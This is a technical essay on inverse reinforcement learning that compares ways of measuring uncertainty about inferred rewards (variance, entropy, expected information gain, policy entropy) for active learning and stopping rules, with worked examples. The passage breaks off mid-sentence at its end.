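# Measuring reward uncertainty by its effect on policies in inverse reinforcement learning

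## Why demonstrations leave part of the reward unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a way to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. It represents those goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Engineers use IRL for tasks that are hard to describe as a reward but easy to demonstrate, such as flying a helicopter or driving in traffic. Economists have long fitted almost the same model to workers' choices between job offers, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that one common version of the economists' model is mathematically identical to one common version of IRL.

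No amount of demonstration data can determine the reward uniquely. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by characterising the set of all rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal. This set always contains more than one reward. For example, it always includes rewards that are equal everywhere, because they make all behaviour equally good.

This matters most when the learner can request more demonstrations. Because demonstrations take an expert's time, an active learner selects the situations in which the expert will act. It ranks the possible requests by a score called an acquisition function, and it stops making them when a condition called a stopping rule is met. Both depend on some measure of what the learner still does not know. If demonstrations can never resolve part of that uncertainty, the choice of measure determines whether the learner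 keeps making requests that cannot help and whether it ever has grounds to stop.

### Rewards, policies and regret

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. In IRL, the learner usually knows all of this except the reward.

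A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. Write V(s) for the highest value any policy can reach from s. The optimal action value Q(s, a) is then the value of taking a now and acting optimally ever after:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

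Regret is the value an agent loses by following a given policy instead of the optimal one under the same reward: V(s) − V^π(s), averaged over starting states. It is also called policy loss or expected value difference. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Anyone deploying it would want to know how much worse its policy might be than the best one under the demonstrator's true reward. They also sketch a stopping rule in which the robot keeps requesting demonstrations until, with high confidence, its regret is within an allowed margin.

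### From demonstrations to a distribution over rewards

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed that the learner keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of settling on one. Its example is a small MDP in which the demonstrator keeps returning to a loop of three states. A high reward in any one of the three would explain the behaviour, and the data give no reason to prefer one of these explanations.

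Their method, Bayesian IRL, needs a prior over rewards and a model of how a demonstrator with a given reward acts. The usual model is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b and Q is the optimal action value under r. The constant β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 the choices are uniformly random. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the demonstrator takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. As β grows without limit the demonstrator becomes perfectly optimal.

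Treating the choices as independent given the reward, the learner multiplies their probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole set of demonstrations D. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over rewards once the learner has taken the demonstrations into account:

P(r | D) ∝ P(r) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, r).

The prior encodes knowledge of the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states should have little reward, and a Beta prior when a few goal states should have a large reward.

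A learner's apprentice policy is the policy it would carry out on its current knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected regret over the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward, because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the reward. The learner can therefore act well without being confident that any particular reward is correct.

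### Directions in which the likelihood is flat

In the Boltzmann formula, the log-odds of choosing action a over action b in state s are β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)), so choice probabilities depend only on differences between action values in the same state. A change to the reward that shifts all the action values within each state by the same amount doesn't affect these probabilities, even if the amount varies between states. Such a change is an unidentified direction, because moving the reward along it doesn't change the probability of any demonstration.

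The simplest case is adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends. This raises every value by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so the agent's choices don't change.

The general case is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced as a way to speed up learning without altering the optimal policy. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

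r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The reward decreases by Φ(s) when the agent leaves s and increases by the discounted potential of the next state. Over a long run these terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the first, −Φ(s). Every value from s therefore falls by exactly Φ(s), regardless of the agent's first action or the policy it follows afterwards. In the Boltzmann formula, the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Adding the constant c to the reward is the special case Φ = −c/(1 − γ).

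Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count these directions for a close relative of the Boltzmann demonstrator, one who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so a fully known policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. In a grid of 100 squares with four moves, that is 100 free numbers out of 400. They also prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any value function, exactly one reward produces both. Even unlimited observation of the demonstrator therefore gives no direct information about how good it is to be in a state.

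*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that data from an ordinary Boltzmann demonstrator also determine the reward up to shaping. If the reward may also depend on the next state, the data cannot determine how an expected reward divides among the possible outcomes of an action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for randomness-seeking demonstrators to continuous states and actions, where shaping is again the only ambiguity apart from the rewards for state-action pairs the demonstrator never visits.

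A more restrictive reward model removes some of these directions. If the reward may depend only on the state, shaping by Φ is possible only if, in each state, every action leads to the same expected Φ. A constant Φ always meets this condition, so the additive constant usually remains unknown even when the demonstrations determine the rest of the reward. In tasks that end, however, adding a constant to each step's reward encourages or discourages delay, which would affect the demonstrator's choices.

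Whether demonstrations reveal the scale of the reward depends on the demonstrator and on what the learner knows. Doubling every reward doubles every difference in action value. A perfectly optimal demonstrator acts exactly as before, so its choices don't reveal the scale. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 who faced a difference of 1 now faces a difference of 2, and picks the better action 88% of the time instead of 73%. A learner can infer the scale from this error rate if it knows β, but otherwise it can infer only the product of β and the reward. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take β as known and remark that this is usual in the field.

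Mistakes also show how bad the inferior actions are. An optimal demonstrator never takes an inferior action, so the data would look the same whether that action's reward was slightly too low or disastrously low. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes a slightly inferior action fairly often and a disastrous one almost never. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) notes that noisy demonstrations supply a ranking of the actions and not just the best one.

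This ambiguity is tolerable because shaping does not affect regret. It lowers the values of the optimal policy and the apprentice policy by the same Φ(s), so the difference between them does not change. Therefore, if the demonstrator is Boltzmann with known β, changing the reward on reachable states in any direction the demonstrations leave undetermined does not affect the apprentice's regret in the environment where it learned. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that ambiguity is harmless when all the compatible rewards lead to the same result downstream.

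### Two actions with unknown rewards

A minimal example shows how differently the measures behave. The task has one state and ends after a single choice between two actions, so each action's value is its reward. Under the learner's prior, the rewards r₁ and r₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

We can rewrite the two unknowns as their difference d = r₁ − r₂ and their sum u = r₁ + r₂, each with prior variance 2. The covariance of d and u is the variance of r₁ minus the variance of r₂, which is zero. Since d and u are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. The demonstrator picks the first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), which does not depend on u. The demonstrations therefore update only the distribution of d, and d and u remain independent in the posterior. The distribution of u stays at its prior, with variance 2, however many demonstrations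 there are.

Since r₁ = (u + d)/2, its posterior variance is (2 + Var(d))/4, which is (2 + 2)/4 = 1 before any data and falls to 0.5 as Var(d) goes to zero. The same holds for r₂. In the limit the two rewards are perfectly correlated, because the learner knows their difference exactly but has learned nothing about their sum.

Suppose the true difference is 1, β is 1, and the demonstrator picks the first action 73% of the time, as the model predicts. The posterior then changes as follows.

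| Demonstrations | Variance of the difference | Variance of the sum | Variance of each reward | Chance that the apprentice picks the worse action | Expected regret | Joint differential entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 2.84 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.512 | about 1 in 700,000 | below 0.0000001 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.501 | negligible | negligible | −0.15 |

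By the hundredth demonstration the decision is settled, yet each reward keeps more than half of its prior variance. A learner told to stop once that variance drops below 0.4 would never stop requesting demonstrations. Demonstrations cannot reduce the variance below a certain floor, and a designer cannot simply set the threshold just above it, because the floor depends on the prior. If each reward has a prior variance of 100, the floor is 50. If the prior variances are 1 and 4, the sum and difference of the rewards are no longer independent, so learning the difference also gives some information about the sum, and the floor for both rewards is 0.8. In a large MDP, the designer would have to calculate the floor for every reward entry.

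More data does not overwhelm the prior here, as it usually would. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), a review of Bayesian statistics, lists a positive definite information matrix among the conditions for that result, meaning that the log-likelihood must curve downwards in every direction around its peak. Along u it does not curve. Only an assumption, such as r₂ being exactly 0, can bring the floor to zero. Economists make an assumption of this kind when they fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Skalse and colleagues describe adding constraints as the common response throughout reward learning. These constraints yield a unique reward by assumption, without further evidence from the demonstrator.

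Differential entropy, in the last column of the table, has the opposite fault, because it keeps falling long after the apprentice has stopped making mistakes. It is the version of entropy for continuous quantities, and for two rewards jointly it tracks the logarithm of the area over which the posterior spreads. As the difference between the rewards becomes precise, the posterior narrows in that direction but stays as wide as before in the direction of the sum. The area therefore shrinks toward zero, and its logarithm falls without limit. Each tenfold increase in demonstrations takes off about another 1.15 nats, and the entropy turns negative somewhere before the thousandth demonstration. Zero has no special meaning here, since quoting the rewards in cents instead of dollars would add 9.2 nats to every entry without changing what anyone knows. The drop from one row to the next doesn't depend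 on the units, and only that drop matters for ranking questions. A threshold on entropy will always trigger eventually, at a point unrelated to whether the apprentice is ready to act, whereas a threshold on variance may never trigger.

In the example so far, the chance of picking the wrong action and the expected regret have moved together, but they no longer do if the two actions are worth exactly the same. The demonstrator then splits evenly between them, and the learner never becomes sure which is better. With a typical even split, its chance of picking the wrong one is still about one half after 100 demonstrations or 10,000. Expected regret still falls, from 0.56 at the start to about 0.08 after 100 demonstrations and 0.008 after 10,000, because the learner becomes sure that a wrong choice would lose almost no reward.

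### Drawing rewards from the posterior

With more than a few states, nobody can write the posterior down, so learners draw samples from it. They usually use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of rewards that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward vectors. At each step it picks a neighbouring vector at random and computes the action values under it. If the current policy is no longer optimal, PolicyWalk updates it with a few rounds of policy iteration, a standard planning method. It always accepts the move if the new posterior density is higher than the old one, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. Because this rule uses only the ratio, the learner doesn't need to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum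 to one.

Flat directions do not stop such a sampler, provided the prior is proper, meaning that it integrates to one. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) makes this point for unidentified models in general. But Ramachandran and Amir offer an improper prior, equal to 1 everywhere, as one option for a designer who does not want to bound the rewards. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither that prior nor the likelihood, so the posterior has infinite total mass, and a random walk in that direction would drift.

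The other difficulty is computation, since judging a candidate reward requires planning under it. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states, provided the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to one over the number of states. They considered this condition harmless because rescaling a reward does not change its optimal policy. Lopes and colleagues object that rescaling does change the likelihood, and hence the posterior. Their objection is correct for a demonstrator whose β stays fixed. They also note that without the rescaling, the bound on the number of steps becomes exponential in the dimension of the reward. In a grid world of 100 states, their own sampler took around 12,000 samples and had to solve an MDP for each. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel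 Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still names planning inside every sample as the main computational burden, while *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variational approximation of the posterior to reach larger tasks.

The learner can use its sampled rewards to measure its uncertainty in three ways. The first is how widely the rewards themselves vary, which is the natural measure when the researcher wants to learn the reward, as when biologists use IRL to study what motivates mice in a maze. The second is how much the induced policies, the behaviour each reward gives rise to in this environment, disagree about what to do in a state. The policy entropy of Lopes and colleagues is a measure of this kind. The third is how large the apprentice policy's regret might plausibly be, given the regret each sample assigns to it. Brown and Niekum bound this quantity. In the two-action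 example, the rewards remain spread out as demonstrations accumulate. Disagreement about the better action disappears if one action really is better and persists if they tie, and regret goes to zero in both cases.

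## The case for measuring uncertainty about the reward itself

The best case for measuring uncertainty about the reward is that it can help the learner choose its next question. In the two-action task, the variance of each reward stopped falling at a floor while the joint entropy fell without limit, so neither gave a sensible threshold for stopping. But to choose its next question, the learner only needs to know how much each possible question is expected to reduce its uncertainty, and that reduction can be meaningful even when the total uncertainty is not.

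### Expected information gain

Suppose a learner wants to know some quantity ψ. It is considering a question x, to which it will receive an answer y. The expected information gain is the fall in the entropy H of its beliefs about ψ, averaged over the answers it currently expects:

EIG(x) = E[H(ψ) − H(ψ | x, y)].

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, take this definition from the theory of experimental design, where ψ can be whatever the experimenter cares about. The expected gain equals the mutual information I(ψ; y | x), which is symmetric, so the learner can also compute it from the answers:

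EIG(x) = H(y | x) − E[H(y | x, ψ)].

Here H(y | x) measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the subtracted term measures how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew ψ. This form is much easier to use in IRL because it needs entropies over a demonstrator's actions rather than over a reward with hundreds of entries.

Bajgar and colleagues apply the idea to demonstrations and call the result Reward-EIG. The question is a starting state s₀, the answer is the trajectory τ that the expert produces from there, and the quantity of interest is the whole reward r:

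α(s₀) = I(τ; r | s₀, D) = E_r E_τ [log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀, D)].

The probability of a trajectory under a given reward is the product of its transition probabilities and the Boltzmann probabilities of its actions. Averaging that product over the posterior gives p(τ | s₀, D). The transition probabilities appear in both probabilities and cancel.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the score by drawing rewards from the posterior and simulating a few Boltzmann trajectories for each. They then compare each trajectory's log-probability under its own reward with its log-probability under the average of all the sampled rewards. In their experiments, 20 sampled rewards with two trajectories each were enough. Scoring the starting states took about 6 seconds per question, compared with about 20 seconds for sampling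 the posterior. Concentrating the simulated trajectories on promising starting states worked as well as spreading about twice the budget evenly.

In the two-action task with β = 1, the learner initially considers both actions equally likely, so the entropy of the demonstrator's first choice is 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If the learner knew the true difference between the rewards, the average entropy would still be 0.54 nats, because the demonstrator makes mistakes. The expected information gain from the first demonstration is therefore 0.15 nats. The expected gain from the next demonstration falls to about 0.005 nats after 100 demonstrations and about 0.0005 after 1,000. It shrinks in the same way if the two actions have equal rewards. In that case, the demonstrator's next choice stays as unpredictable as the first, but almost all of that unpredictability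 would remain even if the learner knew the reward.

In the gridworld that Bajgar and colleagues use as an illustration, one corner is a "jail" that the agent can never leave and where every action has the same effect. The demonstrator acts at random there whatever the reward is, so p(τ | r, s₀) equals p(τ | s₀, D) and the expected gain from starting in the jail is exactly zero.

### Why unidentified directions do no harm

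Reward-EIG counts information about the whole reward, including the parts that no demonstration can reveal. To see why this costs nothing, split the reward into θ, which determines the probability of every possible demonstration, and η, the position along the unidentified directions. In the two-action task θ is the difference between the rewards and η is their sum. The chain rule for mutual information gives

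I(y; θ, η | x) = I(y; θ | x) + I(y; η | θ, x).

The last term is the expected gain about η from the answer when θ is already known. Given θ, the probabilities of the answers do not depend on η, so this term is zero. The expected gain about the whole reward therefore equals the expected gain about its identifiable part, and ranking questions by either quantity gives the same order.

Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023) use the same split in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, for any problem where only some of the parameters matter. They note that the second part is zero exactly when the data are independent of the unwanted parameters given the wanted ones. This result still holds when the prior links θ and η, as it does in the two-action task if the prior variances are unequal. A demonstration then changes the learner's beliefs about the sum only through its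 beliefs about the difference, and the chain rule doesn't count that information twice.

In the two-action task, the entropy starts at 2.84 nats. Of these, 1.77 come from uncertainty about the sum of the rewards, and they remain after a thousand demonstrations. They make the level of entropy hard to interpret, but they cancel when the learner subtracts one entropy from another.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, make the standard objection to measuring reward uncertainty. They study learners that ask people to compare pairs of trajectories, and argue that identifying every parameter is wasteful when many parameters give the same reward and many rewards give the same behaviour. When no answer could tell the rewards apart, this objection holds for the current level of variance or entropy, but not for the reduction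 expected from asking a question. The objection still applies when answers can distinguish rewards that lead to the same decisions.

Experiments show the difference between how uncertain a learner is and how much a demonstration would reduce that uncertainty. In their workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues tested a learner that always started the expert in the state whose action values had the highest entropy. In the gridworld with the jail, it did better than random questions at first but later did worse, because it kept returning to states where demonstrations could not reduce the uncertainty. Unknown penalties for mud, water and lava are a likely cause. An expert who starts on lava pays the penalty for that cell whichever way it moves, so its first move reveals little about the size of the penalty, and the action values stay uncertain. The learner that used expected information gain did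 not keep returning to such states.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give a geometric version of the argument for the randomness-seeking demonstrator in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the information in a demonstration by the curvature of the optimal value as the reward changes. High curvature in a direction means that a small change of reward in that direction would visibly change the expert's behaviour, and zero curvature means that the direction is unidentified. Their learner chooses among versions of the environment by the logarithm of a determinant, which is twice the expected information gain when the posterior is Gaussian. The calculation is restricted to directions in which at least one version has curvature.

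They also take a precaution that doesn't follow from the chain rule. With finite data, random variation in the observed trajectories can push a point estimate of the reward along directions that the data don't constrain, so they project those directions out before fitting. Exact Bayesian inference wouldn't need this step, but a learner that works from a point estimate or a few dozen posterior samples is more vulnerable to the problem.

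### When the reward is the thing wanted

Statisticians often value a model's parameters for their own sake, as Bickford Smith and colleagues point out, whereas in machine learning the parameters usually matter only for the predictions they yield. IRL has users of both kinds. Besides the work on mice, Bajgar and colleagues mention research into drivers' preferences. A traffic researcher might want to know how much extra travel time a driver will accept to keep a longer distance from the car in front. An apprentice's regret doesn't matter here because nobody will deploy one.

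The main finding of a study may even be a fact that an apprentice could ignore. If a mouse never enters a brightly lit corridor, an apprentice that imitates the mouse has nothing more to learn about that corridor, but a biologist may still want to know whether the mouse mildly dislikes light or is terrified of it.

Bajgar and colleagues define success in such studies as the lowest possible posterior entropy after the demonstrations, which is equivalent to maximizing the average log-probability that the posterior assigns to the true reward. Researchers using Reward-EIG pursue this goal one question at a time. They still have to be careful about what they report, because the demonstrations support conclusions only about θ. A list of posterior variances for individual rewards would mix uncertainty that more demonstrations could resolve with uncertainty that no demonstrations could. It is safer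 to publish trade-offs between outcomes that the animal or driver actually chose between.

### Asking which reward function is better

Questions about reward functions can also provide information about the reward. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) consider an engineer who adjusts a hand-written reward until the agent behaves well in a training environment. An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats the final version as evidence about what the engineer really wants. It assumes that the engineer picks a reward w with probability proportional to exp(β × the true reward earned in the training environment by the behaviour that w produces).

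The running example is an agent that buys flights. The user would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She sets weights for price and layovers, sees the agent pick the nonstop flight at $7, and thinks she is finished. The agent never wrongly picked an overnight flight in training, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise them, and it later buys one. Inverse reward design cannot recover her preference, because it learns from her final weights only that the $7 flight was best.

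Active inverse reward design replaces the single large choice with a series of small ones. For example, it might ask the user to choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers, one leading to a $6 flight and the other to an $8 flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but choosing the $8 flight reveals that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. The method scores each set of candidates by its expected information gain about the true reward, which is the unpredictability of the user's choice minus the unpredictability that would remain if her true reward were known. Without the subtraction, the method would favor questions that the user herself could answer either way.

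The algorithm asks two kinds of questions. In a discrete query, the user picks from a short list. Scoring every possible list of five from a pool of 100 candidates would take about 75 million evaluations, so the algorithm builds the list one candidate at a time, which takes about 500. In tests, this did as well as searching 10,000 random lists. In a feature query, the user sets the weights of one to three features, and the algorithm fixes the other weights at values that make the answer informative.

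Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight shopping, with 100 flights described by 20 features each, and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. The learner asked 20 questions in one training environment. They then measured its regret when it planned with its posterior mean reward in 100 new environments. Most experiments used a million possible true rewards, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. In an experiment with 10,000 possible rewards, even small queries chosen at random led to lower regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing queries by information gain did substantially better than random choice, and the advantage grew as less uncertainty remained.

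These results come from simulated users whose error rate was given to the learner. Another experiment shows how reward uncertainty can mislead. The true reward included interactions between features, but the learner modeled it as a weighted sum of features. Although its posterior entropy became low, its regret in the test environments stayed high. Low entropy means only that the posterior is concentrated on one of the rewards the model allows.

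Features that never appear in the training environment pose a different problem. Their weights can't be identified there, so a learner that chooses questions by information gain will rightly ask nothing about them. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) responds by asking each question in a batch of environments and adding new batches as the agent meets them. Until the learner has learned the new features' weights, its planner avoids states where rewards sampled from the posterior differ, either by assuming the worst sampled reward or by subtracting a multiple of the variance. The level of reward uncertainty is useful here because the planner uses it to decide where to be cautious.

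### Asking for critiques of a trajectory

Cui and Niekum, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, have the robot propose a trajectory and ask a person to divide it into good and bad segments. Their method, ARC, suits users who can recognise a mistake but can't operate the robot. It also collects many labels with little effort from the user. In their 8 × 8 gridworlds, a user needed about two dividing marks on average to label all eight steps of a trajectory.

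ARC treats a good label as evidence that the action was optimal. The likelihood of a good label is the Boltzmann probability of that action, and the likelihood of a bad label is one minus that probability. This model is rough when actions tie, since two equally good actions would each have only an even chance of a good label.

To score a step, ARC computes how far the distribution over rewards would move, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, if the person called the step good and how far if they called it bad. It then weights each distance by the probability of that label and adds the two. Without the weights, the robot would favour steps it is 99% sure are good, because a bad label there would change the distribution a lot. The weighted sum equals the expected information gain. ARC then adds up the gains along a trajectory, assuming the more likely label at each step and giving later steps less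 weight because they depend on more assumed labels.

Building the most informative trajectory one action at a time could produce a path that wanders back and forth, which a person would struggle to judge. ARC therefore considers only trajectories that are optimal for some reward drawn from the posterior. It still requires a lot of computation, because scoring each step requires two new runs of the sampler, which solves an MDP at every move.

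Cui and Niekum know that many rewards share an optimal policy. They defend their measure by arguing that new evidence never enlarges the set of possible rewards, so entropy should fall as informative answers arrive. The chain rule is a better defence, because their argument has two problems. Entropy cannot rise on average, but a single surprising answer can raise it. A fall in entropy also would not by itself show that the robot had asked the right question.

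In their own small example, a 5 × 5 gridworld, entropy fell from 232 to 160 between the first and second questions, but policy loss fell only from 32% to 28%. Between the third and fourth, entropy fell by just over 1, and policy loss dropped from 24% to zero. This is a single run, but it shows that the amount of information gained about the reward can be a poor guide to how much the policy improves.

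### Questions that change no decision

The remaining objection concerns directions in reward space that demonstrations identify but that don't affect what the apprentice does. Bajgar and colleagues give the example of a state that the apprentice already knows to avoid. Reward-EIG may keep favoring demonstrations that reveal exactly how bad that state is.

Two one-step choices, with β = 1, show how this happens. In the first, the learner knows that the safe action is better than the dangerous one, but not whether the difference is 1 or 4. In the second, the actions differ by 0.5 and the learner has no idea which is better. A demonstration of the first choice has an expected information gain of 0.075 nats, because a demonstrator would take the dangerous action 27% of the time if the difference were 1 and only 2% of the time if it were 4. A demonstration of the second has an expected information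 gain of 0.030 nats. Reward-EIG therefore selects the first choice for demonstration, where the apprentice's regret is already zero, and leaves the expected regret of 0.25 in the second unchanged.

The learner will eventually ask the useful question, since the information gained from repeating any question shrinks, but the delay can be long. Once demonstrations outweigh the prior, the expected information gain from the next demonstration of a two-action choice is about 1/(2n) nats after n demonstrations of it, regardless of the stakes. A learner with 100 separate choices of this kind would end up asking about all of them almost equally often, even if its apprentice would only ever face five.

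In an example from Bickford Smith and colleagues, a learner must predict an unknown smooth function between 0 and 1, but measures it only at widely spaced points far outside that interval. Each measurement provides about 0.35 nats of information about the function as a whole, so the total grows without limit, while the information about those predictions goes to zero. Ellis and colleagues propose that the designer state which differences between rewards matter, for example whether two rewards rank trajectories differently. The learner then picks the question whose answer should make two rewards drawn from its updated posterior agree most closely by that standard.

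Narrowing the target also carries a risk. Sloman and colleagues show that a learner with mistaken beliefs about parameters it does not care about can be led away from the truth about the parameters it does care about, if both affect the data. For example, if an outcome depends on the sum of two effects, a learner that wrongly believes one effect is small will attribute too much of the outcome to the other, and its error can grow without limit. Something similar could happen in IRL, because the reward in a distant state influences the expert's choices in nearer ones. Interpreting those choices correctly may require learning the distant reward, even if the apprentice will never visit that state. Unidentified directions cannot cause this problem because they do not affect the expert's choices.

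The main reply to the objection is that the two aims often coincide. If the apprentice may start anywhere, most of what demonstrations can reveal about the reward bears on some decision it will have to make. Bajgar and colleagues found that in random gridworlds where every cell was a possible start, questions chosen for information about the reward improved the policy about as much as questions chosen for information about regret. When they allowed only two starting states, much of the grid no longer mattered to the apprentice, and questions about the reward no longer improved the policy as much as questions about regret.

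## The case for measuring disagreement among induced policies

A learner that only needs to act well can measure its uncertainty about behaviour rather than about the reward. It computes the policy that each plausible reward induces and requests a demonstration in states where those policies disagree. It treats two rewards that induce the same policy as the same hypothesis, however much their values differ.

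Lopes and colleagues introduced this approach in 2009, in what they describe as the first paper to apply active learning to IRL. They first consider a state with only one available action. Every reward induces the same policy there, so the learner gains nothing from a demonstration in that state, even if it knows nothing about the reward. They add that the posterior is a distribution over whole reward functions and does not distinguish between states, so the learner cannot directly use the posterior's variance to choose which state to ask about.

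The argument works against a learner that picks the state where the reward is most uncertain, but not against one that uses expected information gain, which is also zero in a state with one action because the learner can already predict the answer. A better reason for comparing policies is that a learner using expected information gain can choose questions whose answers change no decision.

### Computing policy entropy

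The method of Lopes and colleagues repeats five steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. Solve the MDP for each one and record the policy it induces.
3. For each state and action, divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals. Count what share of the N policies give the action a probability in each interval, and call the share in interval k μₖ.
4. Compute the entropy of these shares, −Σ μₖ log μₖ, and average it over the actions. The result is the policy entropy of the state.
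5. Ask the expert for an action in the state with the highest policy entropy, and add the answer to the demonstrations.

Suppose a state has two actions and K is 10. If every sampled policy gives the first action a probability above 0.9, all the samples fall in the same interval and the policy entropy is zero. If half the policies give that action a probability of 0.95 and half give it 0.05, the policy entropy is 1 bit (0.69 nats).

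The learner needs the intervals because action probabilities are continuous, and it would otherwise have to use differential entropy, which has no meaningful zero. When the entropy over intervals is zero, the sampled policies agree to within the width of an interval.

Policy entropy does not include uncertainty along the unidentified directions, because moving the reward along them does not change the induced policy. Lopes and colleagues meant it to measure only uncertainty about what the expert would do in particular states, which is the uncertainty that questions can reduce.

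Solving an MDP for every sample takes the most computation. Lopes and colleagues also give a version that needs less, which uses gradient ascent to find the most likely reward and then samples only near it. In a grid of 100 states, this took about 70 MDP solutions, compared with around 12,000 for full sampling. But if the posterior has several separate peaks, a learner that samples around one of them will miss the disagreement between peaks, which may be the disagreement it most needs to resolve.

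Lopes's later talk, *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extends the method to whole trajectories. The learner treats each state's policy entropy as a reward, solves the MDP to find the path that collects the most of this reward, and queries along that path.

### Where it saved demonstrations and where it did not

In the simplest test, an agent moved left or right along 21 positions from −1 to 1 to find the maximum of a quadratic reward function. The true reward was −(x − 0.15)², and the learner had to infer the peak's position and the curvature. The expert had already demonstrated the three positions at each end, so the peak had to lie between −0.8 and 0.8. The learner then queried the expert at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, after which the sampled policies agreed at every position.

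Lopes and colleagues note that this is roughly the bisection method, since each answer shows which side the peak is on. The 15 positions not yet demonstrated leave 16 places where the policy could switch from right to left, so no method could be sure of finding the switch with fewer than four answers. They set β to 500, so the expert made almost no errors. A noisier expert would have had to repeat some answers.

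They also tried a continuous "puddle world", where the learner had to infer the locations of the goal and the penalty zone (the puddle), and the sizes of the reward and penalty. The learner's queries were concentrated near the goal and the puddle, where a small shift in either would change the best action.

In a 15 × 15 grid where the learner did not know which of the 225 cells held the goal, active learning needed about a third as many demonstrations as random questioning to reach the same policy error, averaged over 50 trials. In a 10 × 10 grid where every cell had its own unknown reward between 0 and 1, active learning had no apparent advantage over random questioning, again over 50 trials.

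Lopes and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the two problems. When there is a single goal, an expert who moves right in one cell rules out many possible goals, which settles the best action in many other cells. Unconstrained rewards can produce any policy, so a demonstration in one cell does not restrict the policy elsewhere, and the learner has to ask for a demonstration in every cell.

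This explanation is probably too strong. Even when rewards are independent across cells, the best actions are not, because one cell with a high reward affects the best action in all the cells around it. Bajgar and colleagues used expected information gain in grids with independent rewards and did better than random questions. The approximation may also have contributed to the null result, since the learner represented its uncertainty about 100 rewards with 40 samples taken near a single estimate.

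### Predictive action entropy and the problem of ties

A similar-sounding measure, predictive action entropy, averages the induced policies into a single action distribution and takes its entropy. Kweon and colleagues used it in 2023 to request whole trajectories. As Bajgar and colleagues describe the method, the learner uses the averaged policy to predict where the expert would go from each possible starting state, adds up the action entropy at each state along the way, and picks the start with the highest expected total.

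Averaging the sampled policies removes the distinction between disagreement and noise. Suppose half the policies give an action a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The average is 0.5, the same as if every policy gave 0.5, so with two actions the predictive action entropy is 1 bit in both cases. Policy entropy with K = 10 is 1 bit when the policies disagree and zero when they all give 0.5.

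For a demonstration of one action, rearranging the earlier formula for expected information gain separates the two:

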